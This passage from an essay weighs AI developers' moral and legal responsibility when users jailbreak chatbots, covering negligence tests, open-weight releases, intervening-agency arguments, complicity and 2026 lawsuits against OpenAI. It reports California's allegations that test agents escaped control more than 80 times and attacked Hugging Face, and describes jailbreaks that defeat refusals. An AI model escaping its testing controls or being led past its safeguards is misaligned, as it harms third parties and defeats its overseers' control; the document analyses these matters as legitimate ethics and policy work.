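The reply can also prove too much. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* questions whether companies should offer AI systems to the public if nobody can ensure that they are safe. Requiring certainty would also rule out cars, ladders and aspirin. A better approach is to treat withholding the product as one more precaution and count what people would lose by it. With the stronger filter, the chance of the £20 million fraud is 5%, so the expected loss is £1 million. If the chatbot is worth £50 million to its honest users, the company may release it. For a system that could help someone start an epidemic, the loss, L, would be so large that even a small probability of it might justify keeping the system from the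 public.

Sam Altman recently told Politico that the world should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general, quoted him when she announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in October 2026 and said that she and her colleagues refused to accept this, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). We all accept some road deaths, so Altman's remark is hard to deny as a general point about useful technology, but it doesn't excuse harm that an easy precaution would have prevented. The people who benefit may also not be the people who suffer. Joan, for example, had never used the chatbot, and nobody asked her what she was willing to accept.

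### Models that anyone can download

The choice of how to release a model matters most when a developer publishes its weights. The developer can't recall the copies or stop people from removing the refusals, so it has to take nearly all of its precautions beforehand. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can still replace a weak filter after launch, and it has to keep taking due care for as long as it offers the product.

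Both tests need to be applied to each precaution the developer could have taken. Suppose a developer could spend £2 million on teaching a downloadable model to refuse fraudsters, but fraudsters would strip out this training so easily that the chance of our £20 million loss would fall only from 20% to 19%. P × L is then just £200,000, so leaving the training out was not negligent. But suppose the developer could instead have kept the weights private and filtered requests on its own computers, which would have cut the chance to 5% at a total cost of £2.5 million. That alternative passes Hand's test and gives a score of about 0.11, so the developer's mistake, if it made one, was to publish the weights.

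Developers of downloadable models often reply that people lose much more than this when weights are kept private. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patients' records to anyone, small firms can adapt it to their needs, and independent researchers can study how it works. Happe and colleagues point out that openness also lets people check what a hacking tool does, but shows attackers how to remove the safeguards. These benefits are real, and informed people disagree about whether they outweigh the danger. The answer may also depend on the danger. Publishing weights adds little to the risk of fraud if fraudsters already have dozens of capable models, but it could add a great deal if a model has a rare and dangerous skill.

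The delay between the release of a private model and a downloadable one of similar ability therefore matters. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two recent downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading private models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Half a year gives software companies time to find and repair flaws before attackers can look for them with a model that never refuses. This makes safeguards on private models useful, though some people consider them futile because anyone who wants the same abilities without them need only wait. A developer that publishes a model's weights shortens the delay, and it should have to explain why the benefits couldn't wait.

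Misuse of these models is also harder to trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, so the developer may never learn how its model was used. Safeguards are weakest in some of the areas where mistakes could do the most harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a survey of 375 AI tools for biology, of which only 3% had any safeguards. Among the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and more than three-fifths of those were fully open. Many such tools are useful for medicine, so it would be unfair to call all their makers reckless, but few of them could say that they had tried a safeguard and it had failed.

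### The defence that the product has many uses

Companies sometimes say that an AI system is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and that its maker is no more to blame for misuse than a power company is for what people do with its electricity. Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, find this argument appealing at first but puzzling on reflection, because it is unclear why a product's good uses should cancel out its harmful ones. They identify six factors that explain when the argument is persuasive, and apply them to generative AI. On their approach, the argument may succeed for one product and fail for another.

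A comparison with kitchen knives helps show where this defence might fail. A knife maker can't see what its customers do at home or make a knife that cuts carrots but not people, so it can only choose whether to sell knives. A company that runs a chatbot receives each request in words, often with the purpose stated, and can refuse that request while granting millions of others. It can therefore block many of the bad uses and keep nearly all the good ones. The more precisely it can do this, the weaker the defence becomes.

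The developer of a downloadable model is in some ways closer to the knife maker, because it can't see or refuse requests either. But the knife maker had no choice about this. If a developer could have run its model as a service and kept the ability to refuse requests, it can't use its lack of control as an excuse without first defending its decision to release the model for download.

The defence is stronger when the question is foresight. A product that people can use for almost anything will have uses that no sensible team would think of, and we should forgive a developer for missing the strangest. But the defence doesn't excuse a failure to foresee fraud, which people have committed with every new means of communication. It also doesn't help much if the developer has advertised the product for a particular purpose. A company that promotes its chatbot to schools can't say that it made a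 general tool and had no special reason to think about children.

### Ignorance, competition and inevitability

Developers also say they did not know. Suppose our company left out the £2 million filter because it believed the chance of the fraud was 2% and the filter would cut it to 0.5%. On those figures, P × L is only £300,000, and leaving out the filter looks sensible. That judgment depends on whether the company was entitled to its belief. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a doctor who is too lazy to read the warnings he was sent about a medicine, honestly believes it is harmless, and gives it to a patient with a heart condition, who dies. They would judge him by the probabilities he should have had if he had read the warnings. Likewise, if the company would have learned from an ordinary round of testing that the true figure was 20%, we should put 20% into the formula.

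A developer is sometimes unaware of harm because it failed to monitor its systems. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It says that by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. If that is right, the delay is stronger evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate than that the company was blameless.

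Knowledge may also be spread across a large company. One engineer might know about the weakness, another might choose the release date, and a manager unaware of the weakness might approve the launch. This is the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that each can blame the others. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) argues that it is wrong to treat the engineers who build AI as if they had no moral say in their work. It cites studies in which engineers did see themselves as responsible for more than their assigned role, but lacked a professional community that could examine their choices. An engineer who raised a concern and was overruled may have a good excuse, but the company has a much weaker one because it decides how information is shared among its staff.

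A developer may argue that if it spends months on safety, it will lose its customers to a competitor that doesn't. Suppose the £2 million filter would also cost our company £5 million in sales. If we count both sums as the burden, B is £7 million and leaving out the filter is no longer negligent. But honest customers who move to an equally good rival lose very little, so most of the £5 million is a loss to the company and not to the public. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do count costs to the agent, and with N at £10 million the company's score falls to 0.045. Some allowance for competitive pressure is fair, but losing sales is more like the gang's threat to dock Neil's wages, which did not excuse him, than its threat to beat him.

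A subtler version of the excuse is that customers would move to a rival with worse safeguards, so more people would get hurt if the careful company fell behind. That could be true, and it gives a careful company a reason to stay in business. But a company that leaves out a filter to compete is no longer clearly more careful than its rivals.

Those who say that a harm was inevitable go further and claim that somebody else would have released a similar system anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a group of fishermen who all catch too much, so that the fish stocks collapse. A fisherman who justifiably believed that the rest would overfish whatever he did has a low score, because he could expect his own restraint to change almost nothing. If all of them believed this, each has a low score, but the group scores close to 1 because together they could easily have saved the fish. Halpern and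 Kleiman-Weiner find this "somewhat disconcerting" and think that people judge each fisherman both as an individual and as a member of the group. A developer can therefore say that its own restraint would have made little difference, but people can still ask whether it tried to agree on limits with other developers or supported laws that would bind them all.

A second answer comes from Beckers, who thinks that people should first make the harm as unlikely as they can and then, if possible, make it unlikely that they will be the ones who cause it. A company that is certain a rival would help Neil can't protect Joan by refusing him, but it can still avoid being the company that helped to rob her. Many people take this view of weapons dealers, who rarely get much sympathy for saying that the customer would have bought from someone else. Those who care only about results will think the second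 step pointless. Even they should ask for evidence that the harm was inevitable, because companies tend to claim this to justify what they had already decided to do.

### What the developer told the public

Suppose our company buys the filter and then advertises its chatbot as "impossible to misuse". It has taken due care, but it has also lied. A bank that believes the advertisement might cancel its own checks for machine-written letters, and a parent might stop looking over a child's shoulder. Overstating safety is a separate wrong because it takes away people's chance to protect themselves. It is wrong even if nobody is harmed, just as it is wrong to sell a car with a false safety certificate even if the car never crashes. Honesty doesn't make up for carelessness either. If the company left out the filter and said so on its website, it would have deceived nobody, but Joan would still have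 lost her money.

This wrong is at the centre of a group of lawsuits against OpenAI. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own state's courts. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states pay particular attention to what it told parents. They allege that it created a false appearance of safety in several ways, including by rating its app for ages 12 or 13 and over and by pledging more of its computing power to safety research, a pledge they say it broke. They also say that the risks to teenagers and the wider public were foreseeable, and that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying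 it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

The states coordinated the eight lawsuits against the company and share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The lawsuits are therefore not eight separate judgements against the company, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young people that many other AI products lack. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "no system can be perfect" and reports that it would keep adding safeguards. OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that the states' allegations may all concern events before then. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, said in October that some of the new protections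 did not work as intended.

OpenAI told reporters that no system can be perfect. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a single failure proves carelessness, but a much weaker answer to the charge of misleading people. To judge that charge, we would have to compare what OpenAI told parents with what its own tests showed at the time. It has a good defence if it told parents about the failures as plainly as it spoke to reporters. But if it knew of serious failures and told parents that the product was safe for their children, it wronged them, however hard the failures were to prevent.

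California's suit, a month later, makes a similar accusation about experiments the public never saw. The state alleges that OpenAI said it tested its models in secure surroundings with robust monitoring, but removed safeguards for experiments, broke its own internal policies and carried on despite evidence that its precautions were too weak. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had told the public of only 27 such incidents. California wants a court to order changes and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation of its unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

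The difference between 80 and 27 looks bad, but we need to know what the other incidents were. If an agent briefly reached a website it should not have, and did nothing there, a company could reasonably leave that out of a public report. If several of the undisclosed incidents resembled the attack on Hugging Face, it would be hard not to call the omission misleading. The state complains that OpenAI has refused to give it the details.

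OpenAI has publicly described how the July attack happened, and said in August that it was isolating its tests more strictly, tightening limits on their internet access and adding monitoring. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, and that the lawsuit seemed to target OpenAI alone for something "every major AI lab" had found, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). His point about other labs may help OpenAI against the charge of careless testing, since a problem shared by every major lab is probably hard to solve. That argument doesn't help against the charge of misleading the public, because a company that knows a problem is unsolved has more reason to disclose it.

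## Whether a deliberate jailbreak relieves the developer

Suppose the company behind Neil's chatbot was careless. A good filter would have caught his lie, and the company could easily have afforded one but neglected to install it. The company may still argue that its carelessness no longer matters, because Neil, a competent adult, deliberately defeated its existing safeguard in order to commit a crime, which makes the crime his alone.

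Many people find this obviously right, and many others find it obviously wrong. Three different arguments support it, and each needs its own answer.

### Does the user's choice break the chain?

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known version of the argument in their book *Causation in the Law* (1959). Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, quotes the principle they found in English and American law. If a second person freely, deliberately and knowingly steps in, intends the harm or recklessly risks it, and is not working with the first person, the law normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility. Applied to Neil, the argument runs like this:

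1. When someone freely, deliberately and knowingly does harm, people who contributed earlier are not responsible for it unless they were working with him.
2. Neil freely, deliberately and knowingly robbed Joan.
3. The company was not working with Neil.
4. So the company is not responsible for Joan's loss.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it would clear the company only of responsibility for Joan's loss. The company could still be to blame for running a careless service.

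Neil's act certainly seems free and informed. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists the conditions courts set for a person's intervention to break the causal chain. The person must be a responsible agent, which rules out the very young, the insane and the very drunk. Nobody may have coerced him, and the earlier party must not have supplied his motive. He must also be gravely at fault, usually because he intended the harm. Neil meets all these conditions. Leah is 15 and in despair, and it is much less clear that she meets them, so the argument is weak when the user is a child in crisis.

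It is harder to explain why a free act should clear everyone who contributed before it. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, draws on psychological experiments to show that people do give special weight to deliberate choices in their everyday causal judgements, as Hart and Honoré thought. But this doesn't settle whether those judgements are fair. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish, who shared the intuition, admitted that its source was "a bit mysterious".

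In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Honoré argued that if we never cut off responsibility at a later person's choice, we would have to share our successes and failures with everyone who made them possible. A student's exam result would belong equally to her parents, her teacher and her doctor, and she would lose part of her sense of who she is. This is a good reason to hold Neil specially responsible for the robbery, but it doesn't show that he alone is responsible, since a teacher can take some credit for a student's result even though the student sat the exam.

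Courts have also found the principle hard to apply consistently. In *Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who supplied a drug to an addict had not caused the addict's death, because the addict chose to take it. Du Bois-Pedain (2021), in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, finds it strange to treat an addict craving his next dose as a model of free choice. She also points to a gunman who used a hostage as a shield. A police officer fired and killed the hostage. The courts still held the gunman responsible for the death, although the officer's shot was voluntary enough for a civil court to find negligence.

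She prefers a rule from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought that the more expectable a person's voluntary behaviour is, the less likely it is to break the causal chain. Behaviour can be expectable because people tend to act that way, or because the earlier party knew something special about the person. Fraudsters lie, so a fraudster's lie to a chatbot is highly expectable. But Feinberg also asked how strongly the earlier party pushed the person to act. The company didn't push Neil at all, and his own greed explains most of what he did. Under Feinberg's rule, then, the company still bears some responsibility, but Neil bears most of it.

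### "We never meant it to do that"

The second argument appeals to what the developer wanted:

1. A developer is responsible only for what its system does when it works as intended.
2. A jailbroken system does what the developer was trying to prevent.
3. So the developer is not responsible for what a jailbroken system does.

A developer isn't excused merely because a jailbroken system isn't working as intended. A bridge that falls down isn't working as its engineers intended either, and we don't excuse them for that reason. In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, which is about civilian AI systems that end up in wars, Trusilo and Danks (2024) argue that developers bear some responsibility for any use they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they wanted it or thought of it. Similarly, someone who throws a rock at another person's head is still to blame if they refuse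 to think about where it will land.

They add that a developer may free itself of this responsibility by actively making the bad use less likely, such as by testing the system from several points of view and monitoring how people use it. On their view, then, good intentions alone are not enough to relieve a developer.

The developer's intentions still affect how much we blame it. A company that wanted Neil to rob Joan would be monstrous, while a company that merely failed to stop him is at worst careless or reckless. The fact that Neil had to trick the chatbot is good evidence that the company did not want him to use it for this.

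### Answering for someone else's crime

The third argument is about fairness:

1. It is unfair to blame anyone for a wrong that somebody else committed.
2. Neil committed the fraud, and the company did not.
3. So it is unfair to blame the company for the fraud.

Feinberg wrote that "there can be no such thing as vicarious guilt". One person's greed cannot make anybody else greedy. But Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, also cites the legal philosopher John Gardner's point that my actions include contributing to yours. If we blame the company for leaving a weakness that a fraudster used, we are blaming it for its own conduct.

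The company does have a grievance against Neil, which Bazargan-Forward explains with the example of a building worker who carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight. A vandal takes it for a joyride and wrecks somebody's property. By stealing the bulldozer, she turns the worker's carelessness into a contribution to a crime he would have hated to be part of, so she wrongs him as well as the property's owner. The worker has no such power over her, because he can give her an opportunity but cannot make her take it.

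Neil wronged the company in this way, and it can fairly be angry with him. But Bazargan-Forward does not think the vandal's conduct makes the worker's carelessness any better. If the vandal escapes, the victims may still demand compensation from the worker. Likewise, Joan can reasonably tell the company to take its grievance to Neil and still ask why it had no filter.

A legal system can also punish the jailbreaker without relieving the developer of liability. Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes criminal offences for users who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, while keeping developers liable for harm to the public.

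### Causing somebody else's free choice

Blomberg thinks a person can be fully to blame for a crime that somebody else freely commits. He imagines a gangster, Stringer, who wants Mouzone dead. In one version, Stringer shoots at Mouzone with an 80% chance of killing him, and does. In another, he tells the violent Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered Omar's lover. Stringer knows there is an 80% chance that Omar will then decide to kill Mouzone and succeed, and Omar does. In both versions, Stringer does something he controls, intending and expecting it to lead to Mouzone's death, and it does. Blomberg sees no reason to blame Stringer less for the killing when Omar freely chose to carry it out than when Stringer fired the gun himself.

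Michael Zimmerman had already attacked the idea that a later person's free choice lessens an earlier person's responsibility, in *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* (1985). Blomberg cites him for the view that what matters is whether the earlier person could foresee where their act would lead. The argument against relief can therefore be put as follows:

1. People can be responsible for harm that they foresaw, or should have foreseen, as a result of what they did.
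2. Another person's free choice can be one of the steps they should have foreseen.
3. So another person's free choice does not, by itself, relieve them of responsibility for the harm.

Some philosophers would reply that Stringer is responsible for telling Omar, or even for Mouzone's death, but not for Omar's act of killing. But if the company is responsible for Joan's loss, she is unlikely to mind that Neil alone is responsible for the act of stealing.

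A more serious difficulty is that Stringer wanted Mouzone dead, while the company did not want Joan robbed. Blomberg accepts that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another's crime is less than fully to blame for it. His argument therefore refutes the claim that Neil's choice removes all of the company's responsibility, but it does not show that the company is as guilty as Neil.

He also accepts that a principle like Hart and Honoré's may be good legal policy, because courts judge after the event and often cannot tell what an earlier party foresaw. This reason is weaker when the earlier party is a company whose test results and emails record what it expected.

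Zimmerman's article is less damning for developers when read alongside his argument that ignorance excuses most careless people. On his view, a company might be excused if it showed that it had honestly never seen the danger, but not by blaming Neil.

### The guard's excuse

A nightwatchman who sleeps through a burglary is still at fault, even though the burglars chose to steal. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a customer's house went out and left the front door unlocked, and a thief came in and stole jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the English Court of Appeal still held the decorator liable because his duty was to guard against thieves. The House of Lords later applied the same reasoning in *Reeves*, the case of the man who died in a police cell.

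The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks:

1. Someone who has a duty to guard against an act cannot excuse a failure to guard against it merely by saying that the act took place.
2. Developers have a duty to guard against people who deliberately seek harmful help.
3. So a developer cannot excuse its failure merely by saying that somebody deliberately sought harmful help.

The law does not usually hold people liable for failing to prevent harm, and Joan had no contract with the company, so a developer might deny that it has any such duty. But the current Stanford Encyclopedia entry lists three exceptions: people with a special status, such as a parent; people who have undertaken to help, such as a lifeguard; and people who caused the danger, such as a driver who has knocked somebody down. A company that promises the public that its chatbot refuses criminals has made such an undertaking. Even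 without a promise, it helped to create the danger by offering the chatbot.

The danger is a better basis for the developer's duty than the safeguard is. If the duty came only from the safeguard, a company could avoid it by having no safeguards, and the most careless developers would be the hardest to blame.

The argument has a limit. A nightwatchman who kept a proper watch is not at fault if twelve armed men overpower him. Similarly, a developer cannot excuse itself merely because someone jailbroke its model, but it can cite in its defence how hard the jailbreak was to prevent.

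### Foreseeing a crime without foreseeing the criminal

A company may be able to foresee that some users will jailbreak its chatbot even if, as companies often truthfully say, it could not have foreseen what a particular user would do. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of jailbreaking it to commit fraud. The company can be almost certain that any particular user won't do this, but it should expect about ten such frauds. If the users act independently, the chance that none of them does it is about 1 in 22,000.

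Kadish observed that a harm is less probable when it requires a second person to act. That is true of one shopkeeper and one customer, but a company with a million customers can be nearly certain that somebody will do wrong, even if the chance that any one of them will is tiny.

The two kinds of foresight call for different precautions. Knowing that about ten of its users will turn out to be fraudsters gives the company a reason to fit a filter that applies to everyone. But the company would need evidence about Neil himself to justify closing his account before he has done anything suspicious.

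If the company is to blame for its weak filter, it is also to blame for Joan's loss in particular, even if it had no idea that she would be the victim. A council that leaves a deep hole in a pavement doesn't know who will fall in either. But if Mrs Ahmed falls in and breaks her leg, we would blame the council for her injury as well as for the hole, because the risk of that sort of injury is what made leaving the hole careless.

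Lawyers call this the risk theory. It limits responsibility to the type of harm that the careless act made more likely, as Honoré's entry explains. He also shows why the theory can be hard to apply. For example, someone wrongly blocks a footpath, so a walker has to go along a canal, and a stranger throws her in. It is unclear whether being thrown into the canal is the same risk as falling in.

The answer is easier for a fraud filter, because the filter is meant to reduce the risk of deliberate fraud, which is the crime Neil committed. But suppose the missing filter would also, by chance, have blocked a harmless-looking invitation that a man used to lure his former wife to a meeting, where he attacked her. Leaving out the filter was careless only because it raised the risk of fraud, so we should not blame the company for the attack, even though its carelessness played a part in it.

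### Is the developer an accomplice?

If the company shares responsibility for the fraud, we need to know what kind of responsibility it has. Philosophers disagree about whether a person must intend to take part in a wrong to be complicit in it.

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in it, even if their own part makes no difference. He discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that removing one crew would hardly have changed the result, yet each airman was still part of what they did together. Kutz's principle applies to the alleged members of Storm-2139, the network that Microsoft accuses of selling access to jailbroken AI services, because each would have known that he was playing a part in a shared business. It does not apply to an ordinary developer that expects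 some users to commit fraud but does not join them in it.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin require less for complicity. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their book of the same name, they define it as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong. People who plan and carry out a wrong together are each principals rather than accomplices. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues explain in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (2024) that, on this account, someone can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. A person is complicit if they contribute voluntarily and know, or are culpable for not knowing, that they are contributing and that the act is wrong.

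Lepora and Goodin then ask how complicit someone is, using a list of factors that we can apply to the company behind Neil's chatbot.

| Factor | What it asks | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Badness | How bad was the main wrong? | Serious, since Joan lost her savings |
| Voluntariness | Did the contributor act freely? | Yes; nobody forced it to offer the chatbot |
| Knowledge of contributing | Did it know, or should it have known, that it would be helping? | Depends on whether it knew, or should have known, that such lies worked |
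| Knowledge of wrongness | Did it know that the thing was wrong? | Yes; everyone knows that fraud is wrong |
| Centrality | How much did the wrong depend on its help? | Depends on how well Neil writes without a chatbot |
| Proximity | How near was its help to the final harm? | Fairly near, since Neil sent what the chatbot wrote |
| Reversibility | Could it have undone its contribution? | Perhaps, by raising the alarm before Joan paid, but not afterwards |
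| Timing | Did it help before, during or after the wrong? | Before |
| Planning | Did it help to make the plan? | No; the plan was Neil's |
| Responsiveness | Did it adapt to the wrongdoer's plan? | The chatbot tailored its messages to Neil, but nobody at the company did |
| Shared purpose | Did it want what the wrongdoer wanted? | No |

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the formula that combines these factors:

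blame for complicity = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is responsibility, which covers voluntariness and both kinds of knowledge. B is the badness of the wrong. C is the size of the contribution, which covers everything from centrality to responsiveness. S is shared purpose.

Suppose B is 0.6 and C is 0.5, using invented scores between 0 and 1. If Neil's trick was new and the company had tested its safeguards well, the company's R might be 0.1 and its score would be 0.03. If a tester had reported the trick six months earlier, R might be 0.8 and the score would be 0.24, eight times as high. Suppose also that Carl, who sells jailbreaks, advertises them to fraudsters. If his R is 1 and his S is 0.5, he scores 0.3 for his contribution and another 0.5 for sharing the fraudsters' purpose.

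Oddly, the badness of the wrong does not affect the part of the formula about shared purpose. Carl would get the same 0.5 if his customers stole £40 instead of £40,000. The scores are therefore best for seeing which facts raise or lower blame.

Jailbreaking is not itself one of the factors, so a jailbreak can affect the result only through them. It may show that the company had no reason to expect its chatbot to help, which lowers R, and it tends to confirm that S is zero. A jailbreak method that the company already knew about does not change R.

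Stanbury and colleagues add that complicity is always blameworthy *pro tanto* (so far as it goes), but not always all things considered. An accomplice owes a moral response, such as reducing its part in the wrong or explaining why that part was justified. A developer whose chatbot does far more good than harm may have a justification, but it still has to explain it.

### A weak lock

People who want to relieve the developer of responsibility often compare a jailbreak to a burglary. If a burglar forces a cheap lock and steals the television, we blame the burglar, and it would be unkind to criticize the householder for the lock.

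We are gentle with the householder because she is the victim, but the company behind Neil's chatbot is not the main victim. It is more like a quarry that keeps explosives in a shed with a lock any teenager could open. If a thief takes some and hurts a passer-by, the thief is guilty, but the passer-by also has good reason to blame the quarry. She would have much less reason if the thief had needed a week with specialist tools to get through a steel door.

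Even a quarry whose explosives are stolen differs from a chatbot company in two ways. The explosives are already in the shed when the thief arrives, but a chatbot writes its reply in response to the jailbreaker's request, which gives the company a chance to refuse at that moment. On the other hand, the quarry can keep its shed locked, whereas a chatbot has to answer millions of strangers to be useful.

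### Medicine with and without a seal

In 1982 somebody poisoned capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller, in shops around Chicago, and seven people died. Anyone could then open and reclose a bottle without leaving a trace. Few people blamed the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, which recalled about 31 million bottles and brought the medicine back in sealed packaging. The US government soon required tamper-resistant packaging for similar medicines.

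A company still selling capsules in unsealed bottles a few years after the 1982 Tylenol poisonings could not have excused itself by blaming the poisoner, because by then every manufacturer knew of the danger and had a cheap way to reduce it. Seals did not prevent every poisoning. In 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking a poisoned Tylenol capsule from a sealed package, and Tylenol's maker stopped selling the capsules over the counter.

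This is the most useful of the three comparisons because it shows how a criminal's act can excuse a company at one time but not at another. For AI, the equivalent of 1982 is long past. Users were jailbreaking ChatGPT within weeks of its launch in 2022, so a developer today can hardly call jailbreaking new, even when the particular trick is.

The comparison fails when a company runs its own chatbot, because the company has more control than the manufacturer had. The poisoner tampered with the medicine after it left the factory, where the manufacturer could not see him, but the company produces every harmful reply on its own computers. The medicine is more like a model that people download, which the developer cannot watch after release. A buyer can also see that a seal has been broken, but Joan could not see from her screen that Neil had tricked a chatbot.

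### A gun sold lawfully

A shop sells a rifle to a man who passes every check and gives no cause for alarm. A month later he shoots his neighbour. Most people would not blame the shop, even though it knew that a few of the guns it sells each year end up in crimes.

People would judge a seller differently if it had suspected the buyer. *An ethical defense of safer supply* describes the philosopher Gregory Mellema's view that someone who provides a key ingredient of a crime enables it. If Red sells Pat a gun to murder Zed with, and Pat does, Red is complicit even if Pat could have bought a gun elsewhere or used a kitchen knife. The US Supreme Court set a demanding standard for aiding and abetting in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico alleged that American gun makers knew some dealers were selling illegally to traffickers, but the Court held unanimously that Mexico had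 not plausibly alleged that the makers aided and abetted those sales.

That ruling gives developers some support, because it suggests that a company does not become an accomplice in law merely by knowing that some customers will do wrong. But an ordinary gun sale is a poor model of a jailbreak, because the murderer does not have to get past a safeguard to use the gun. A closer comparison is a buyer who passes the background check with a forged identity card. The shop's responsibility would then depend on how good the forgery was and how carefully the shop checked it. A shop that accepted an obvious forgery could not claim that the buyer had deceived it.

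The gun shop, like the knife maker, also loses sight of what it sells, while a company that runs a chatbot does not.

### When a jailbreak lessens the blame

Suppose Oscar, a gifted engineer, spends two months and £50,000 looking for a way past an AI company's safeguards against fraud. The company has several layers of protection, pays outsiders to attack them, and fixes what they find. Oscar discovers a method nobody has described before and uses it to defraud a pensioner. Here the jailbreak plausibly lessens the company's blame, perhaps to nothing.

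Few criminals have Oscar's skill, so the company could expect few such attacks. His method was new, and the company could not have repaired a weakness that nobody had found. The resources he had to spend suggest that the safeguards would have put off nearly everyone else. This is all evidence that the company took due care. Oscar's guilt is not further evidence of this, since he would be just as guilty if he had got past the safeguards with one polite request.

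Neil's jailbreak relieves his company of very little responsibility, because his lie took a minute and needed no skill. It would relieve the company of even less if a tester had reported the jailbreak six months earlier and the company had done nothing. Mukherjee and Chang would count heavily against a developer its choice of a filter that users could easily get around when a sturdier one was available. Their example is a system whose only protection against piracy is a list of known pirate sites, although its maker could have used a filter that recognises copyright notices wherever they appear.

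A company can also lose an excuse over time. Oscar's method took two months to find, but anybody could copy it in two minutes if he posted it online. The company may be blameless for his first victim and clearly to blame for the hundredth, if it knew about the method by then and had time to block it.

The harder cases combine a careless company with a brilliant jailbreak. Suppose Oscar had used his method on Neil's chatbot, without realising that Neil's simple lie would have worked. The filter the company should have fitted would have stopped only the lie, and Oscar would still have got through. We can blame the company for leaving pensioners exposed to people like Neil, but it is much harder to blame it for what Oscar's victim lost.

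Some people would object that this treats Neil's company too lightly or too harshly. Glanville Williams, a Welsh legal scholar who followed Hart and Honoré, thought that the last person to act freely and knowingly takes over responsibility from those who acted earlier. He could criticise the company for its feeble filter, but he would hold Neil alone responsible for Joan's loss. Zimmerman would object to considering what each victim lost, since he thinks that the results of a decision do not add to the blame for making it.

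Others would not excuse even the company that Oscar attacked. They would say that testers have found weaknesses in every system they have examined closely, so the company knew somebody like him would come along eventually and released its chatbot anyway. This argument seems too strict when the harm is a fraud of a few thousand pounds, for the same reasons that we let people sell cars. It is much more persuasive if a single successful jailbreak could help someone start an epidemic. A developer that releases such a system is relying on nobody ever being clever enough to break it, so the cleverness of the person who does break it does little to excuse the developer.

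## When the company had signs of what a user was planning

A company with millions of users can be nearly certain that some of them are planning crimes without knowing which ones. In several lawsuits against OpenAI, the parties dispute whether the company had signs of what a particular user was planning. The victims and their families say it should have stopped helping that user, warned somebody, or both.

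### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two men, Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales, and wounded six other people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder. He has pleaded not guilty.

Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in May 2026. State authorities say ChatGPT gave Ikner information about guns, when and where the campus was crowded, and what makes an attack attract news coverage (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Joshi alleges Ikner talked to the chatbot for months, and that OpenAI should have built it to alert someone when the police might need to investigate. Reese Gourley, a student the gunman shot, also sued OpenAI in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

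OpenAI replied in September that it could not have known about the gunman's plan and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October it asked the court to dismiss three lawsuits over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports OpenAI's argument that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product. Joshi has answered that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI here, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. News outlets had reported no ruling on these arguments by early December 2026.

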